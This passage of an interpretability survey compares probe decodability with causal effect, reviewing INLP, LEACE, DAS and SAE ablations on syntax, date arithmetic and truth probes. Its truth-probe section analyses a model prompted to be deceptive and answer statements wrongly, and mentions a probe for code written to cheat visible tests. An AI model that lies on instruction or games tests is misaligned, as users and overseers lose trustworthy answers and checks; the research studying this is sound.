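| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this repetition, removing random directions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so INLP gives no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 12 to 45 directions, yet reduced probe accuracy to near or below the share of the most common label, and their random controls did no harm. They provide better evidence that BERT uses all three properties, though it seems to use them much less than INLP suggested. For dependency labels, the loss falls from 87 percentage points in the original study to 7 with LEACE. INLP also made dependency labels look most important, whereas the other two methods rank the 45-label part of speech first.

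The measured causal effect therefore also depends on the method used to remove the property. INLP overstates how much the model uses a property because it deletes other information too, while LEACE may understate it if the model extracts the property nonlinearly.

### Parse trees and grammar tests in 32 models

Another way to check whether models use the sentence structure that probes find in them is to compare models. If they do use it, models on which probes are more accurate should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

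Their probes recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The structural probe learns a matrix B such that, for the activations h₁ and h₂ of two words,

‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² ≈ number of links between the two words in the tree

The researcher then connects all the words in the tree with the smallest total distance and counts the share of correct links. A second probe restricts B to a rotation followed by a rescaling of each coordinate. A third uses the distances to predict each word's head, the word it depends on.

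Agarwal and colleagues measured behavior with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, for example "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" over the same sentence with "aggravates". They did not intervene on the activations, so this is not a causal measure.

They report regressions, which can be converted into the following correlations across the 32 models:

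| Part of BLiMP | Structural probe | Rotation probe | Head-word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Pronouns such as "herself" match their noun | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Verbs match their subject | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Question words fit the gap they fill | about 0 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Only the values of 0.54 and 0.62 are significant after correction for multiple tests, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that even these are spurious. They also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in an older word embedding. This similarity has nothing to do with sentence structure, yet the probe's accuracy correlated at 0.57 with performance on irregular word forms. However, adding the control probe to the regression did not remove the result for pronouns, so their suspicion rests on the general possibility of spurious correlations.

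Thirty-two models are too few to conclude that probing accuracy does not predict grammatical performance "at all". The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, even if we treat related models as independent. Many of the models also do well on BLiMP, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation.

The comparisons within each model are more convincing because they use many sentences. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the one link that seems necessary, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. In 59 of BLiMP's 67 sets, fewer than five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right.

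The models may still use grammar despite these results. Choosing between "aggravate" and "aggravates" requires information about whether the subject is singular or plural, which a model could track without representing the tree. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction for grammatical number, and changing the component along it controlled whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs. The same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French. A probe for number may therefore predict agreement where a probe for trees fails, because number is closer to what the task requires.

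### Retraining the probe after ablation

In many studies, researchers remove only the direction of one probe and conclude that the model does not use the property if the output barely changes. Jiang (2026) objects in *Refit the Probe* that the property is usually still present after this removal. Jiang trained small networks on three artificial tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones so far (parity), the result of a series of permutations of three objects, and the current depth of nested brackets. Bracket depth is the closest of the three to grammar, since clauses can be nested too.

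After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations of the same layer. In a transformer trained on brackets, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. In Mamba, a network that carries a running state instead of using attention, the original probe's accuracy on parity was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. The two accuracies were within 0.02 of each other in 58 of 60 runs.

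Jiang explains this with a two-dimensional activation, h = (y, y), which stores the same value twice. If the probe reads the first coordinate, ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. Whether the output changes depends on which copy the later layers use. However much the output changes, the ablation does not show whether the model needs y, because y is still available.

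The example depends on how the researcher chooses the direction. The difference of means for (y, y) is proportional to (1, 1), and removing that direction deletes both copies. By the theorem behind LEACE, removing the difference-of-means direction for any property with two values leaves no information about it that a linear probe can use. Jiang's objection therefore applies to directions taken from probe weights, but not to the difference of means.

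His own remedy is to delete the whole subspace found by INLP and compare the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. He measures damage as the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model loses. On parity and permutations, the main text reports a loss of at most 4.9% from removing one direction. Removing the whole subspace reduced above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 3.9%. The contrast between removing one direction and removing the subspace may be less sharp than these figures suggest, because an appendix reports losses of 19% and 32% from removing a single direction in two of the same combinations.

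Most of these tests were also easy to pass. In nearly all networks, the parity and permutation results come from the last of four layers, followed only by a final normalization and the output head. The head is normally linear, so it can hardly recover an answer that new linear probes cannot. The deletion was also not always complete. After 100 directions were removed from an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, the model lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy, but a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's own argument, that loss does not show that the model needed the property, since the property was still decodable.

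The bracket task is a better test because the transformer represents depth in its first layer and three more layers follow. Removing 32 of the 128 dimensions reduced its above-chance accuracy by 83%, while removing random directions reduced it by 4%. This is good evidence that the later layers depend on that subspace, but weaker evidence that they depend on depth specifically, because INLP may have removed other useful information, as it did in BERT. Removing the INLP subspace of another decodable property would be a stricter control than removing random directions.

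A Mamba network trained on parity still solved the task after INLP reduced a new probe to 51.4% accuracy, close to chance. INLP was again applied at the last layer, so the answer had to pass through the altered activation. The information must have survived in a form that the probe missed, perhaps one that the final normalization makes readable, so this run does not show that the model left the information unused.

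### The most readable layer and the most sensitive layer

Researchers often use probe accuracy to decide which layer to intervene on. Jiang tested this practice on three pretrained models that he had fine-tuned to track bracket depth. He removed one probe direction at a time from each layer, with these results:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
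|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 18.6% | 8 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 3.8% | 10 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 0.7% | 20 | 46.3% |

In all three models, ablation did the most damage several layers before the probe reached its best accuracy. The losses varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the largest loss in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, the probe was nearly perfect from the seventh layer on, so which layer counted as best depended on tiny differences. When Jiang trained Pythia-160M on parity or permutations, ablation did the most damage at the same layer where the probe was most accurate.

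The comparison relies on removing single directions, a method Jiang rejects as a test of whether a model needs a property. This method measures how sensitive the model is to losing one direction. A late layer might store bracket depth in many redundant directions, in which case a probe could decode it easily but removing one direction would do little damage.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in BERT, using real sentences and full INLP erasure. When the word was visible, probes recovered its part of speech (one of 12 labels) with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing that information did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points more than with the random control. When the word was hidden, erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes were accurate only near the end of the network.

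Erasure at an early layer can also fail because later layers rebuild the property. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A model could therefore use part of speech heavily and still be almost unaffected by its removal from one early layer. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, a procedure for this problem that erases the property from every layer in turn.

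## What a date probe reads and what date arithmetic uses

Counting the days between March 5 and June 10 requires knowing where both dates fall in the year. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) tested whether language models count the days using the directions from which a probe can read a date. They pair the day of the year, a concept in the input, with the model's answer to a question about duration. Most of their experiments use Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. It answered 42% of the duration questions correctly.

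### The sine and cosine probe

If a probe had to predict the day of the year as a number from 1 to 365, December 31 and January 1 would be as far apart as two days can be. Fadnavis and colleagues avoid this by placing the days on a circle. For day d, the probe predicts two values:

sin(2πd/365) and cos(2πd/365)

March 5 is day 64, so its values are 0.89 and 0.45. The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and it has one weight vector for each value. Its training data were activations for all 365 days, each in ten sentence templates. At layer 1, the second layer, its predictions explained about 99% of the variance in the two values (an R² of about 0.99).

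A high R² is easier to reach than it seems, and it is no evidence that a model has learned anything about the calendar. A probe that recognized only the name of the month, and always predicted the middle of that month, would have an R² of about 0.98. The same kind of probe reached 0.956 on an untrained Pythia 1.4B, because a network with random weights still preserves information about the words in its input, including the month.

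### Two ablations at the same layer

Removing the probe's directions from the layer-1 activation lowered Gemma's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Removing four random directions lowered it by 0.04 points on average.

Fadnavis and colleagues then searched for four directions that affect the answer more. They trained a subspace so that deleting it makes the correct answer as improbable as possible. They call this method DAS, although the original DAS trains a subspace so that swapping its contents produces a predicted output. On 100 questions not used in the search, deleting the four directions reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%.

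The model must use the dates even though the loss is only 0.6 points, because no model can count the days between two dates without them. Layer 1 is too early for Gemma to have finished the calculation, and the later layers can get the dates only from the activations they receive. The dates must therefore also reach those layers through other directions, as in Jiang's example of an activation that stores one value twice. Fadnavis and colleagues have shown that the model does not depend on the particular directions their probe uses.

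### Principal angles and the chance baseline

The cosine compares two directions, but the probe and the DAS search each give a subspace, so we compare them using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. We find each subsequent angle the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the rows of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UVᵀ. The angles are all 0° if the subspaces are identical and all 90° if they are completely perpendicular.

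Fadnavis and colleagues report the mean of these angles. For the probe and the DAS subspace, each with four dimensions, it was 87.9°. (The four-dimensional probe adds the sine and cosine of twice the angle.)

Chance alone would produce an angle this close to 90°, so the angle is not strong evidence of separation. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. With k = 4 and d = 2,304, that is 0.0017. The typical cosine is the square root, 0.042, which corresponds to 87.6°. Simulated pairs of random subspaces had a mean angle of 87.9°, the same as the real pair. The squared cosines add up to 0.0056 for the real pair, compared with an average of 0.0069 and a standard deviation of 0.0025 for random pairs. The probe is therefore about as close to the DAS subspace as a random subspace would be.

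Angles depend on the coordinates, so Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the comparison after whitening the activations. The sum was 0.0057, again within the range expected by chance. The whitening was rough because they estimated the variances in 2,304 dimensions from only 365 averaged activations.

Here the angle between the subspaces agrees with the ablation, but probe accuracy does not. The angle reflects causal effect because one of the two subspaces was selected for its effect on the answer, whereas the cosine of "nurse" and "female" only compares two concepts. If the answer depended on the activation only through that subspace's four directions, deleting anything perpendicular to all of them would change nothing, so the angle and the ablation would have to agree.

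### Similar angles, different damage

Fadnavis and colleagues also removed four-dimensional subspaces that they had found in other ways. Their results undermine the angle as a substitute for intervention:

| Directions removed | Mean angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| INLP for the date | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE for the date | 86.8° | −1.0 |
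| Mean projection for the date | 87.3° | 18.5 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Directions to which the answer is most sensitive | 85.3° | 5.0 |
| DAS subspace | 0° | 42.0 |

LEACE and the directions of greatest variance are almost equally far from the DAS subspace, but removing the first slightly improved accuracy, while removing the second lowered it by 18.5 points. (The paper gives a single figure for mean projection and greatest variance.) One likely reason is that the angle doesn't depend on how much the activation varies along each direction. Removing a direction with large variance can reduce accuracy even if it barely overlaps with the DAS subspace.

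The mean projection result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the model does not use what a probe can read. Mean projection removes the directions along which the average activation changes with the date, and these need not be the directions of the probe's weights, as Model III of the two-dimensional example showed. The loss of 18.5 points could mean that the model uses date information along these directions, or that they contain other useful information. The second possibility would explain why LEACE, which is designed to disturb the activation as little as possible, did no harm. Training a new probe after each removal, as Jiang did, would help to decide between these explanations.

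### Is the DAS subspace the mechanism?

Fadnavis and colleagues treat the four directions as the part of the activation that the model uses to compute durations. They have some good evidence that the subspace is specific to this task. Deleting it did not affect performance on 80 addition problems or 80 counting problems. But accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on problems about removing objects from a group, perhaps because these also require finding the difference between two numbers. Five searches with different random seeds found similar subspaces, with angles of 12° to 34° between them.

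The size of the damage is harder to reconcile with their interpretation. They measure it by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Deleting any one of the four directions raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.51, and deleting all four raised it by 68.8, which is 59 times the sum of the separate effects. They conclude that the directions work as a unit. But Gemma chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a loss of only about 12.5, and a model that had lost only its information about the dates should do no worse than that. Deleting all four directions instead makes the correct answer far less probable than random guessing would, which is exactly what the search was trained to achieve.

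The random controls also remove too little of the activation. Deleting the DAS subspace removes 19% of the activation's length, while deleting four random directions removes 4%. *DecodeShare* (2026), a study of how models choose their next token, warns that removing directions with a large share of the activation can be harmful whatever they represent. Its controls match this share as well as the number of directions. Setting the component to zero makes the problem worse, because it also deletes any part that is constant across questions and so carries no information about particular dates. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the language they write in, keeps the average component in its ablation.

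It is also unclear what the subspace represents. According to one of the paper's appendices, the subspace's directions are closest to the embeddings of "January", "February" and "March". According to another, the SAE features closest to it at layer 1 respond to "is", the last word of the duration questions. If the subspace mainly encoded the month, it should overlap with a probe for the month, but the angle between them was 88.5°. If it mainly encoded "is", deleting it might disrupt how the model handles the question without affecting the dates. The subspace also depends on the question's wording. On questions that asked for the same kind of comparison in different words, deleting it lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%, so about half of the model's original accuracy remained.

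Results from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, are further evidence against a single four-dimensional mechanism. A search for twelve directions did not recover the original four, as it should have if there were such a mechanism. Deleting the twelve lowered performance by 35 points instead of 44.

A more direct test would be to swap the subspace's contents between questions. A researcher could take the question about March 5 and June 10, whose answer is 97, and insert the contents from a question about April 5 and June 10. If the subspace carries the dates, the answer should fall by 31. Until someone gets this result, it is safest to say only that interfering with the subspace easily disrupts the model's answers to these questions.

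### Month-sized steps in attention

Fadnavis and colleagues also propose a mechanism for the counting. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another by comparing a query vector from one with a key vector from the other. For every head in Gemma, they computed queries and keys from the average activation for each day of the year. They then averaged the scores of all pairs of days equally far apart.

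In 24 of the 208 heads, some distances had much higher or lower scores than the rest. These distances clustered around 30 and 61 days in both directions, or roughly one and two months. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the same clusters, and neither model had a cluster at seven days. On this account, the heads collect information about dates in steps of a month or two. The MLP blocks of layers 18 to 25 then convert positions in the year into a duration and correct for the different lengths of the months.

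There is little evidence that the model uses the monthly pattern to count. Like the date in the probe's directions, the pattern is often present where it has little effect on the answer. Across all heads, the strength of the pattern had a rank correlation of only 0.035 with the head's estimated effect on the answer. Removing ten heads with strong patterns raised the loss by 0.49, but four of them accounted for nearly all of the increase. The other six were all in layers 23 to 25. The detection method also flagged 133 heads in Pythia 1.4B before training and only 62 afterwards.

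### Other models, probes and tasks

Deleting a DAS subspace made accuracy collapse in all four models tested. Accuracy fell from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. Deleting random subspaces lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on average. Fadnavis and colleagues report the ratio of the two losses, which is 1,050 for Gemma 2 2B and over 500,000 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These ratios are not meaningful because they divide by losses that can't be distinguished from zero, so the differences in percentage points are more informative. The paper reports angles only for the two small models, and those for the larger two are in its released files.

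Better probes did not reduce the angle to the DAS subspace. Fadnavis and colleagues trained a small neural network, a kernel regression and a random forest to predict the date, then found the directions to which each one's predictions were most sensitive. The mean angles between these directions and the subspace were 87.9°, 88.4° and 88.7°, respectively. A probe that identified the month with 90% accuracy was also as far from the subspace as the original probe. All of these targets describe a single date, but the answer depends on the difference between two. A probe for the duration itself would be a better candidate for finding the directions that the answer depends on.

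Beyond dates, the evidence consists of two small experiments on Gemma 2 2B:

| Task | Questions | Accuracy before | After removing the probe's directions | After removing the DAS subspace | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two single digits | 25 | 100% | 100% | 32% | 88.1° |
| Moving along a number line | 60 | 20% | 26% | 0% | 88.4° |

The model solved only about 12 of the number-line problems to begin with. Fadnavis and colleagues dropped a third task, naming capital cities, because the model got none of 50 right. Even small models can name Paris as the capital of France, so the prompts or the scoring were probably at fault.

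They nevertheless suggest that probes fail this way in general, and they support this with a theoretical argument. A probe's weights depend on how the activations vary together with the label, while the most damaging direction depends on how sensitive the output is to changes in the activation, so the two need not coincide. This is correct, but it implies only that the directions will usually differ, which would be true even if they were just 30° apart. The chance baseline doesn't show how far apart to expect them to be, because it describes random subspaces, and both of these result from training. Whether probes are typically no closer than chance to what a model uses is an empirical question, and results from three tasks with the same search method aren't enough to answer it.

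Studies of other tasks have found similar conflicts, though none repeats the date experiment. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether the true answer to a question was yes or no, but adding the probe's direction to the model's activations in increasing amounts did not consistently change the model's truthfulness. The largest amount tested was 8.6% of the activation's typical length, so a larger amount might have worked.

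Other results fit less well with a general separation between what a probe can read and what a model uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A probe on the whole activation was equally accurate at every layer, although interventions worked only in one region. A probe restricted to the intervention's direction was informative in layers 0 to 15, which include that region, so the information a probe could read and the information that had a causal effect were in the same place. Tiwari and colleagues also found that a truth probe shares some features with the model's computation, and that removing those features changes the model's answers.

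## Truth probes and the features that change a model's answer

The date experiments compared whole subspaces, whereas Tiwari and colleagues split one probe direction into components and tested which of them affect the model's answer. Their probe predicts whether a statement is true, and they pair truth with the model's own answer, "True" or "False", rather than with another concept. Another study, on checking arithmetic, first found a subspace that controls the model's answer and then tested whether the truth could be decoded from it.

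### Truth directions

A truth direction is a concept direction that separates activations for true statements from activations for false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presented evidence for such directions using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". *MURANO* (2026) repeated one of that paper's steering experiments, discussed earlier, and got effects of 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. *The Geometry of Truth* also found that probes trained on one topic worked on others. Wording does not explain this transfer. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, where the original probes had scored 96% and 99%.

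*The Geometry of Truth* also derived a direction from nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. This direction was a poor probe for truth, but in LLaMA-2-13B it made the model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the direction from statements about cities (0.70 against 0.77). Truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95 in the test statements, so shifting the model toward "likely" could easily look like shifting it toward "true".

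A language model might develop a truth direction because the direction helps it predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows in a small transformer that this can happen when true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

Negation complicates the picture. *Truth is Universal* (2024) separates a general truth direction from one that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write the model as

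activation = topic mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose that t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). Going from false to true then moves the activation by (2, 4) if the statement is affirmative and by (2, −4) if it is negated. These two truth directions have a cosine of −0.6. A probe with weights (1, 2), which suits affirmative statements, gives true negated statements a score 6 points lower than false ones, so it gets them backwards. Averaging over both polarities leaves only t_G.

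Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked almost every negated statement the wrong way round. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%, close to the 4 to 1 ratio in the example. The shares were equal by layer 12, and the general direction dominated after that. The probe direction also depended on the prompt. For simple facts, adding the question "Is the following correct?" produced a direction almost at right angles to the one found without it. Speaking of *the* truth direction of a model is therefore risky without naming a layer and a prompt.

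### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues used t_G at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under a prompt from Long and colleagues that tells the model to be deceptive and to assess each statement incorrectly. An honest and competent model says "True" exactly when a statement is true, so we can't tell whether a probe tracks the statement's truth or the model's answer. The deceptive prompt makes the two differ, and t_G still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

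Their SAE has 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and coefficient fᵢ, the probe's score is, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error,

w·h ≈ sum of fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how well a feature's direction aligns with the probe. They then ranked the same features by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. For this they used the margin

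M = logit("True") − logit("False")

where a logit is the score the model gives a token. The sensitivity of a feature is the average size of the derivative of M with respect to fᵢ.

| Length of each list | Features in both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The lists share about 12% of their features, and the rank correlation is 0.10. Tiwari and colleagues rightly call this overlap weak, but it is nine times the chance level for lists of 200, and the ratio is higher for shorter lists. By comparison, the date probe overlapped with the DAS subspace no more than a random subspace would.

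Choosing t_G over a logistic regression probe made sense because the features such a probe relies on depend on how strongly large weights are penalized. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% regardless of the penalty, but the features with the largest weights changed. Under the strongest penalty, its top 30 features had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the top 30 of the unpenalized probe.

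### Removing equal numbers of features

To compare the groups fairly, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features at a time. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13.0% of the model's answers, compared with 6.1% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for 16 random features. (The 27% in the paper's abstract comes from removing 54 shared features.) The probe's score, however, shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (0.24, relative to its usual size) than when they removed the shared ones (0.05).

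The gap between the groups is smaller on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. With 800 statements, the difference of 3.7 percentage points has a standard error of roughly 1.5, so it is probably real. But a difference this small hardly separates features the model uses from features it doesn't use.

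The random baseline is also lenient. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so subtracting 16 random ones usually subtracts almost nothing.

A wider comparison, averaged over five random seeds, makes the picture less tidy. Each row is again a set of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
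| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features the answer is most sensitive to changed it no more than removing the features best aligned with the probe. Ranking features by sensitivity or by alignment ignores how active they are. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, even if it aligns closely with the probe and the margin is highly sensitive to it. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0 adds nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and a coefficient of 20 adds 2.

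The first row of the table takes activity into account. Tiwari and colleagues trained a set of weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, without using the model's answer. The 16 features they selected this way had the largest effect on both the probe's score and the answers, though only 3 of them were among the 16 best aligned. So the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, fits its ranking by geometric alignment better than it fits the probe.

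Removing the whole direction t_G flipped 18.1% of answers, which supports the same conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues say that the 16 shared features recover two-thirds of this effect. The flip rates do have that ratio, but the two ablations may have flipped the answers to different statements.

Flip rates can also mislead because a group with a low flip rate may contain features with large effects that cancel out. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing 126 flipped only 10%, because removing the additional 30 pushed the margin back the other way. The probe-only group may also contain features that cancel out, and measuring each feature's effect on the margin would show whether it does.

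The method also needs an SAE that captures what the probe measures. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to cheat on visible tests, and the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the best-aligned features flipped about a third of the probe's classifications on the SAE's reconstructions but almost none on the real activations.

### From "True" to "False"

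Tiwari and colleagues break down the flips for 800 statements and 16 shared features:

| | "True" after removal | "False" after removal |
|---|---|---|
| "True" before | 624 | 86 |
| "False" before | 4 | 86 |

Of the 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False". They take this consistency as a sign that the features control the answer. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. If "True" and "False" answers had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would have been from "True" to "False".

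The flips lowered the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%, or by 58 statements, so they did not make it more honest. The drop implies that 74 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one and 16 did the reverse. Since the prompt asks for wrong answers, the model followed the prompt more often after the ablation.

This is odd if the features only indicate to later layers that a statement is true. A model instructed to lie should use that information to answer "False", so removing the features should make it answer "False" less often, but it did so more often. The features may represent a leaning toward the word "True" rather than the truth of the statement. Or they may represent truth, and removing them may weaken a tendency to answer honestly that still competes with the instruction to lie.

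The accuracy figures imply that at least 70 of the 86 flips to "False" were of true statements. This seems to favor the second explanation, but true statements may simply have been easier to flip. If half of the 800 statements were true, then 84 of the 90 that the model already called false were true, which suggests that true statements had margins closer to zero. A uniform push toward "False" would then also flip mostly true statements. Comparing the average change in margin for true and false statements would help decide between the explanations.

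The experiment therefore supports a causal link between the direction t_G and the answer in one model, at one layer and under one prompt. It does not establish that the statement's truth accounts for this link. The weak effect of the probe-only features also does not show that the model ignores truth, since t_G as a whole changes almost one answer in five.

Related studies of the correctness of a model's own work, rather than of a statement in its input, found weaker causal effects. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by searching and backtracking. They could decode whether its reasoning was on the right track, but no direction they tried consistently improved the reasoning. This is less surprising given that a signal that the last step was right does not specify the next one.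 In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), removing a subspace from which correctness could be decoded changed only 1.5% of predictions.

### A subspace that corrects answers without encoding the truth

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports the reverse problem in three instruction-tuned models that judged whether calculations were correct. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent "arithmetic truth", because intervening on it could steer wrong judgments toward right ones. On new examples, however, a probe trained in the subspace to predict whether a calculation was correct performed at chance, while one trained to predict the model's judgment had perfect accuracy.

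Because the task has only two answers, any intervention that reverses the model's judgments corrects every wrong one. The steering result would be evidence that the steered feature represents truth only if the intervention also left correct judgments unchanged.

DAS can find such a subspace because its training rewards control of the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for instance, trains DAS so that swapping the subspace between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. If the model judges most of the training examples correctly, a subspace that contains only the judgment the model is about to give will pass nearly as many of these tests as one that contains the truth.

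If one probe always predicts the model's judgment and another, trained on the same subspace, predicts the truth only at chance, then the model's judgments were wrong about as often as right on the examples tested. The judgment probe's output can also serve as a guess at the truth, and that guess is right as often as the model is. If the model were right 90% of the time, the truth could be decoded from the subspace with at least 90% accuracy. For example, if the model accepts 100 of 200 correct calculations and 100 of 200 incorrect ones, the judgment probe predicts the judgment in all 400 cases but the truth in only 200. Such a sample makes it possible to distinguish the model's judgment from the truth. Balancing the nurses by gender served the same purpose in Model I.

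The perfect score is impressive only if the judgments varied, since a model that accepted nearly every calculation would be easy to predict.

To test the interpretation directly, a researcher could take the subspace's contents from a run in which the model wrongly rejects a correct calculation and insert them into a run on another calculation. The model should then accept the second calculation if the subspace encodes truth, and reject it if the subspace encodes the model's upcoming judgment.

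The study also reports that the models did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, and that they did so by bypassing the subspace. Information about the truth can evidently affect the answer without it. Low decodability in one subspace also doesn't show whether the information can be decoded from the rest of the activation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on whole activations. The probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum even when the model's answer was wrong, but only in deeper layers.

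*The Validation Gap* (2025) suggests why a model might judge a calculation without using its result. The models it examined checked for consistent numbers in middle layers, before they had fully encoded the result. A probe on Qwen-2.5-1.5B could predict the result only in higher layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes decodable later than that of simple facts. If the three models in the ICML study work the same way, the DAS subspace may hold a judgment made before the result is fully encoded.

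The DAS result is therefore weaker evidence for an association between truth and the model's answer than it first appears. It shows that the subspace affects the model's judgment, but the subspace's contents are better described as that judgment. If the subspace holds the answer the model is about to give, its effect on the answer does not establish a link to truth.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared a truth probe with an answer direction in one model, Minerva-7B, using 25 prompts in which a falsehood had displaced the true answer. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but ablating its direction restored none of the 25 true answers. Ablating the direction of the false answer's token restored 11. This difference is partly expected, because removing a token's own direction makes the model less likely to produce that token, whether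 or not the model has represented it as false.

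## Food and service reviews: equally accurate probes that measure different things

Even when a probe predicts its concept accurately, its score may measure something else as well. Suppose a probe should score restaurant reviews for praise of the service, T, and reviewers who like the service usually like the food, N, too. T and N are each 1 for praise and 0 for criticism. N is then a nuisance, a property distinct from the target that may be correlated with it and leak into its measure. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares two possible scores:

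s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

A review that praises the service has an s₂ of at least 1, and any other review has an s₂ of at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive review above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing only the remarks about the food from criticism to praise raises s₂ by α and leaves s₁ the same.

In noisy real data, a correlated nuisance can even improve the AUROC, which is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative review that a score puts in the right order. Suppose N agrees with T in 90% of the reviews of each class. Ranking by food puts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs in the right order, ties 18%, and puts only 1% in the wrong order. A score that relies heavily on food therefore loses almost no AUROC.

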